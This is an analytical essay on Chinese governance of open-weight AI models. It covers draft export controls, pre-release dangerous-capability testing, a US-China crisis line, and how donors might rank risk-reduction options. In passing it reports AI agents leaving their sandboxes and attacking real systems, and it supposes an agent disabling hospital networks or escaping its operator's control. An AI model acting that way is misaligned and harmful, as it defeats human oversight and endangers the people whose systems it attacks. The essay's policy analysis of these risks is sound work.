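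On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed new export controls on AI. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights. That month, China's main economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

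Ding and Anderson link the companies' changes to the export proposal, and the timing fits. The companies may also have had other reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models' cyber skills, and soon their biology skills, would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it can earn more from a closed model. Earlier in the year, it had kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, which Webster attributes mainly to business. It then published weights again with Qwen 3.8.

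It is also unclear how much the changes reduced the danger, since no independent measurement of the weakened models appears to be public. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive cyber material from training is a good compromise but "not perfect". Still, three large developers became more cautious within about a month of what was only a draft, which suggests that Beijing can influence releases without a formal ban.

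### What the export draft would catch

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Outside AI, the draft would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to make them more dangerous.

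A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- It took at least 10^26 calculations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters. None were from Z.ai or DeepSeek, so the size test would have missed GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek Flash models that the FBI found on attackers' systems.

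The top-ten test might cover those models, but it is very vague and a poor measure of danger. A company could need a licence because its model ranked among the world's safest. A separate entry for AI that finds software vulnerabilities tracks danger better because it depends on measured ability. GLM-5.3 might fall under it.

The larger uncertainty is how the rules would treat open release. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that AI technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that open-source exports needing a licence might get one automatically. A real review before a model's weights were first uploaded would give China the pre-release check that its companies lack, but automatic licensing would do little more than record the release.

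A review could help even if officials approved every model, by delaying the release of weights. GLM-5.3 launched 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A 60-day review starting at launch would have given defenders 189 days before the weights came out instead of 143, which would have been enough for defenders who needed 180.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse by non-state actors and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property. The motive matters because officials protecting trade secrets would hold back the most valuable models, even if others posed a greater risk of catastrophe. The draft controls would not restrict use through an online service, which suits both aims because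 the developer keeps its secrets and can still watch for misuse.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, still described it as a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed. One part took effect immediately, so companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts licensing model weights to foreign users as such an export. ChinaTalk suspects that a question on the registration form about exports without a contract refers to open releases. It also thinks companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

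### Can officials see the danger in time?

State-affiliated institutes run some of the dangerous-capability tests that the content rules leave out. CAICT rated two of the 15 models it examined in 2025 as high risk, and one of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code. So the state has people who know what to test for. But Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. Testing also can't keep a model's weights private unless it happens before release.

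Chinese officials may be relying on American developers to find dangers first. Several Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably see any extraordinary behaviour in AI models before Chinese developers did. With American developers about six months ahead, Beijing could then block a release or require a specific fix.

State action might replace company safety work when an accident has made a danger public. After the summer's incidents in the US, a senior official at China's internet regulator called for vigilance about models that leave their sandboxes and attack real systems. But someone would still have to test the next GLM model for the same ability, since even Z.ai didn't foresee how good GLM-5.3 would become at building attacks.

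Chinese officials may also care less about some dangers than foreigners do. China's state security minister wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could threaten Chinese infrastructure. A senior Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China's security with them and because the United States already has stronger models. But criminals can rent the hardware, and people in other countries could be harmed too.

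### Can they stop a company?

Beijing can almost certainly stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules, then launched several major products once the rules took effect. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they could have prevented all three releases.

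The inference is reasonable if officials knew what those models could do. If nobody had tested them thoroughly, the lack of a ban may show only that officials had no particular reason to intervene.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown on open releases, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that a model can help create a pathogen, might lead to one. Even then, officials might accept filtered training data or better refusals and let open releases continue. He expects them to clamp down only when the risks they can't reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of open releases.

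Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, expect "tiered governance", in which companies release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China. Chinese scholars have proposed several versions. Huang Li's would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help find system vulnerabilities. Applied literally, the vulnerability criterion would have kept GLM-5.3 closed.

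The October draft partly supports Cheung and Wang's prediction, because it separates free, licensed and banned technologies. Its easy terms for open source fit Webster's view that Beijing is still undecided. Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing would hesitate to go further. Open models help make up for China's shortage of computing power, give domestic chip makers something to optimise for, and let Chinese banks and the military run AI offline without depending on a foreign supplier.

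So the state can intervene in a company, but it is likely to do so only if officials recognise a danger and consider it worse than losing these benefits. Company tests would make intervention more likely by giving officials something specific to act on.

### Can anyone act on weights already abroad?

Suppose that a month after Moonshot publishes a model, scientists find that it can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus. Beijing could order Moonshot to delete the files and shut down its online service, tell Chinese cloud companies to stop hosting the model, and ban its use in China. These measures would not remove copies already downloaded to computers in other countries, such as Brazil.

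The American government has the same problem. Its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have worked on published weights. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the government later lifted the order. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Some people in Washington have since discussed banning open models from certain countries. A ban would affect law-abiding hospitals and banks far more than criminals with private copies.

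California has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. China has no such requirement. The maximum fines are small for such companies, at $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, but outsiders can read the plans and notice when a company breaks them.

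After a model's release, governments can still warn people, fix vulnerable software, secure laboratories and look for attackers. Chinese officials could help with all of this by quickly explaining what the model can do and how attackers are using it. How much they helped would depend on how much they told other countries.

### What outsiders would find out

China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either. Under the California and New York laws, incident reports also go mainly to officials, within 24 hours in California if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours in New York. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' attacks without such a federal requirement, so Chinese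 and American companies differ more in what they disclose than in what the law requires them to disclose.

Z.ai has already become less open about the vulnerabilities its models find. It published a list of those found by GLM-5.3 on its website, saying that all of them were already public, but later took the list down and said that future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that the government can close such channels even when a company wants to share information. Keeping a flaw private for a while before it is fixed is normal and sensible, but that doesn't explain taking down a list of flaws that Z.ai said were already public.

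Some people within China's system have warned about secrecy. Zeng Yi, the director of a Beijing AI safety institute, wrote in a Party newspaper for officials that a "Chernobyl moment" would be only a matter of time if the world put competition before governance and hid problems. He wants proof that superintelligent AI can be controlled before anyone deploys it.

Secret state testing could still prevent a dangerous release, which would be a large benefit. It would help foreign defenders less, because they would not learn which abilities to prepare for, and it would reassure American companies no more than unpublished company tests do. It is therefore a better substitute for the tests companies use to decide whether to release a model than for the test results they publish.

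### The US-China crisis line

In September 2026 the United States and China launched a consultation framework and a crisis-communication line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. KSL reported in October that the two countries were still making progress on setting up a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

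Such a line could be most useful in the first hours of a fast-moving incident. If an agent running on a Chinese open model started disabling American hospital networks, the US government might suspect a Chinese attack. Chinese officials could say whether they knew of a state operation, ask the developer how the model behaves, and order Chinese cloud companies to cut off any copies taking part. American officials could do the same if an OpenAI agent got into Chinese systems.

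American officials might not believe a denial, especially since Chinese-linked spies have used DeepSeek's models in this way. Technical evidence, such as records from the developer's servers or a method for recognising the agent's traffic, would help. But if the agent ran on a private copy of the model outside China, the developer would have no records of what it did.

The line also depends on each government knowing what has happened in its own country. China's reporting rules help, but officials would still have to decide whether to tell Washington about an accident that might embarrass China. They would also have less to tell if the developer had never tested the model for the behaviour that caused the accident.

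## Judgements of priority among ways to lower global risk

Crisis lines, tests before release and faster patching all take experts, money and political attention, and nobody has enough of these to do everything. Improving safety work at Z.ai or DeepSeek could therefore be valuable and still be a poor use of the next million dollars, if the money would reduce risk more elsewhere.

### Scale, tractability and neglect

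People who set priorities among global problems usually look at three things. Scale is how much harm would disappear if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglect is how little effort already goes into it. Multiplying them gives the value of one more person:

risk removed per extra person = (risk removed per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

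The last factor favours small fields. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours guessed in *China-related AI safety and governance* that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and fewer than 100 of them on coordination between China and the West. If the true numbers were 1,000 and 100, one more person would add 0.1% to governance work as a whole but 1% to the China work. The China work would then be the better choice unless its scale multiplied by its tractability were less than a tenth of the same product for governance work as a whole.

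They might be. A problem may have few people working on it because there is little they can do about it, and someone in London or San Francisco has hardly any say in what DeepSeek releases. The guess also dates from 2021, and the field has grown since.

### What advisers, funders and sceptics recommend

80,000 Hours "sometimes" recommends China-related AI safety work, a rating it bases on what it calls a shallow investigation. It thinks the work could be the best option for people who suit it unusually well, but expects a typical person to have little impact. A large impact requires four things: the person is in the right place at the right time, they have good judgement, AI matters as much as feared, and coordination is possible but wouldn't happen anyway. If the four were independent and each had a 50% chance, all of them would hold about 6% of the time.

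The guide also calls work at leading Western labs high leverage, partly because Chinese labs know and respect them. So someone who cares mainly about safety practices at Chinese labs could have a reason to work on those at American labs.

Funders' priorities are harder to determine. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, nine funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. More than half would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The aims the *Bulletin* lists include biosecurity and cybersecurity (the OpenAI Foundation) and speed limits and off-switches for AI (Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund). None of these aims is specific to China. But Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects on international coordination, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* noted in May 2026 that the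 funder was hiring grantmakers with a China background. Coefficient Giving evidently sees some value in this work, but this evidence doesn't show where the work ranks among its priorities.

Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, makes the most direct case for engagement. Its founder, Brian Tse, argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that Americans use China's supposed indifference as an excuse for a reckless race. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he discussed shared red lines, risk-management frameworks and emergency protocols as routes to cooperation. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, agrees in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together. If they are right that Chinese institutions already take the risks seriously, engagement is more tractable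 than it looks from Washington.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. This is evidence about the scale of the problem, but not about whether better testing in China would reduce it more than better defences everywhere.

McGuire, the main sceptic, would tighten export controls first. He led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries want to keep biological weapons from terrorists, but he doubts that Beijing would keep an agreement that limited its progress and thinks nobody could verify one. He estimates that much tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. That would give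 defenders at least ten more months to prepare, far longer than Z.ai is ever likely to wait before publishing weights.

He gives no calculation for that estimate, and tighter controls would not affect models people have already downloaded. His claim that a wider gap would make Beijing negotiate in good faith is even weaker. He says leading Chinese military strategists believe that arms-control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, so falling further behind might make Chinese leaders less willing to accept limits. He also points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, which is better evidence for the effect of shared fear than of pressure.

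Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much a given amount of work on Chinese safety practice would reduce catastrophic risk, or a numerical comparison with other ways to reduce it. Any ranking, including the one below, is therefore a judgement.

### What each option would change

**Binding safety policies in China** would reach every Chinese developer, including those that would never adopt such policies voluntarily. The proposal to use emergency law shows that regulators already have most of the powers they need. Support for stricter rules is also growing. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment, and technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed. By late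 July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the same reasoning to the general public.

The main doubt is how much outsiders could add, because Chinese officials will decide whether releases stay open, and they have reasons to want this. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models may come to see China more favourably, while American companies keep even their older models closed.

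**Dangerous-capability tests before release** inform the release decision, the one decision a developer can't reverse. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, so a commercial developer can delay a release for this reason. Testing needn't cost much either. Z.ai could presumably remove the refusals from a test copy of its model as cheaply as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, though good biology tests would cost more.

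But a company might ignore a bad result. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that a Chinese company must publish its weights to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning access through the company's own service. Z.ai could therefore lose many foreign customers by keeping a model private. Without reliable measurements, a dangerous model may also pass a badly drawn threshold and spread worldwide, according to The Wire China.

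Outside researchers can develop safety tools for open-weight models without anyone's permission. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems and finds little research on tools made for these models. If an outside researcher published a cheap way to filter training data for a model the size of Kimi K3, Moonshot could use it.

**Technical exchange** gives Chinese researchers tested methods and people to call when they find something worrying. Such exchanges already happen. Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI's technical staff in San Francisco in October 2026. The US-based Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University met in March and compared US and Chinese rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for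 U.S.–China Cooperation*.

The audience for it is also growing. According to a column in Jewish World Review, China's monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But the people who write papers and attend meetings may have little influence over what their companies release.

**Faster patching and screening of DNA orders** protect the targets, so they work against any model from any country. Anthropic's Glasswing programme showed that defenders with early access can find flaws on a large scale. Screening applies later, when someone who already has a model's advice tries to buy the material. Özcan and colleagues want more rigorous screening, and want agencies that know each field to exchange information with AI safety institutes.

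Both measures have gaps, since a hospital may not install a patch for months and an attacker needs only one DNA supplier with poor checks. Neither measure would stop an AI agent from escaping its operator's control, although good patching would leave fewer computers it could spread to.

**Stronger safety practice at the leading US labs** would affect the models most likely to show a new danger first. Outsiders have more influence here, because California already requires published safety plans and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to outside evaluators. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that guardrails like those Anthropic trains into Claude offer little or no defence once open models have the same abilities. That is true of refusals, but American companies also decide how soon defenders hear about a new capability and who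 gets early access to it, which largely determines whether anyone can prepare before open models catch up.

**Agreements to slow down** would be the most valuable option if they worked, because they would give everyone more time, but they are also the least likely to happen soon. Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The state newspaper China Daily called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit". Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

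A narrower agreement looks more realistic. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks were "aimed at halting proliferation" of powerful models to non-state actors. The Chinese ambassador spoke of checking the brakes before setting off. Even a narrower agreement would need institutions to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

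Another proposal, from the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, is for American companies to win users back from Chinese models by regularly publishing capable open models that have passed independent risk tests. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The models could help a bank that wants an agent resistant to hijacking, but they would do little about misuse, because criminals could keep using the Chinese models.

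### A longer hold compared with faster defence

A developer can lengthen the preparation window by holding back its weights, and defenders can make better use of the window by working faster. For example, the window between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights was 143 days. The table shows how long defenders would be exposed under four assumptions: no change, a further 90-day delay in the release, the same delay but with another company publishing an equally capable open model 30 days into it, and defenders finishing in three quarters of the time.

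| Time defenders need | No change | 90 more days of hold | Same hold, rival publishes after 30 days | Defence a quarter faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 37 days | None | 7 days | None |
| 365 days | 222 days | 132 days | 192 days | 131 days |
| 730 days | 587 days | 497 days | 557 days | 405 days |

Defenders who need a year benefit about equally from the longer hold and the faster work. Slower defenders benefit more from the faster work, although vaccine production is presumably harder to speed up by a quarter than software patching is.

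A voluntary hold is weak because a rival can release its own model before the hold ends. In this case, Z.ai would wait 90 days but defenders would gain only 30. A rule that covered every Chinese developer would fix most of this problem, which is a good argument for binding policies over private promises. Faster defence helps whatever other companies do, but it protects only the organisations that manage it, while a hold also helps those that don't, such as a clinic unaware of GLM-5.3.

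Holding back weights also disadvantages honest users. They lose the privacy of running their own copy, and Stanford HAI notes that open models suit places with few resources. A three-month delay seems reasonable for a model that can build working exploits but would be unreasonable for a small translation model, so the hold should depend on test results.

### Could safety exchange make things worse?

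McGuire believes the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to the official dialogue in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This is decent evidence of what Beijing wanted, but it doesn't show that the talks gave China any technical knowledge.

Technical exchange between companies on safety could also pass on capabilities. A developer can use a set of hacking exercises with an automatic checker to test a model, but can also train on it, as Z.ai did with similar tasks for GLM-5.3. Likewise, methods that make an agent more obedient also make it a better product.

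Participants can reduce this risk by discussing thresholds, accident reports and ways to test a model without its refusals, while keeping the exercises to themselves. Translating Chinese safety papers into English is safer still, because it would mostly inform Western readers, who know less about the other side's work. 80,000 Hours cites Jeffrey Ding's observation that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western AI coverage, but Western readers don't quickly get translations of Chinese coverage.

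The other worry is that a company could attend meetings for public relations, citing them as proof of responsibility while it goes on publishing untested models. China's counterpart to UK AISI has a mainly diplomatic role, which does not ease this worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* replies that staying out of the conversation "does not make the risk smaller" and leaves Americans absent while others write the frameworks.

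That reply justifies attending, but it doesn't show that attending lowers risk. The better answer is to ask for something outsiders can check, such as published biology and cyber tests for the company's next open model. If several rounds of meetings produce nothing like this, the organisers should spend their time on something else. Concordia is a useful guide to Chinese developers, but it isn't a neutral judge of how valuable such exchanges are, because they are part of its work.

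Exchange is also more useful before an accident than after one, when foreign researchers can't count on making contacts. The Korea Times notes that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute. Schaefer thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would respond to a major AI incident by closing itself off.

### How the ranking depends on other beliefs

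The best option depends on how long the lag will last, which danger matters most and who will lead.

| What someone believes | What should come first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lag will be a year or more | Stronger practice at US labs | Defenders can finish most of their work before open models catch up |
| The lag will be a few months, and misuse is the main danger | Faster defence and tests before Chinese releases | Attackers get the capability before many defenders are ready |
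| Loss of control is the main danger, and American companies will stay ahead | Stronger practice at US labs | The most capable agents will probably be theirs |
| Loss of control is the main danger, and the lead will almost vanish | Agreements to slow down, with exchange on alignment | Several developers could reach the dangerous level before anyone knows how to control it |
| A Chinese developer will lead | Binding policies and tests in China | No earlier American model would warn defenders |

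People who fear loss of control also see more value in exchange on alignment because progress against that risk is slower than progress against misuse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

The measured lag in Chinese models' cyber skills is four to seven months, and a lasting Chinese lead in 2027 looks unlikely. On those assumptions, an American or European donor with no special ties to China should probably put faster defence and stronger practice at US labs first. Faster defence helps under most of these beliefs, and American companies are closer to the danger and easier for the donor to influence. Testing Chinese open models before release ranks close behind, above general dialogue, because it bears directly on what attackers can download. Such testing would come first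 for someone who thinks the next open models will give real help with a pathogen, since no patch exists for that and delaying release by a few months would not be long enough.

Someone who speaks Mandarin and knows people at Moonshot should rank the options differently, because very few people could persuade a Chinese developer to test a model before publishing it, whereas thousands could take a job in American AI policy. However, 80,000 Hours warns that safety staff at a Chinese company might mainly speed up its progress, so a safety job there is worth taking only if the company's leaders are willing to act on test results.
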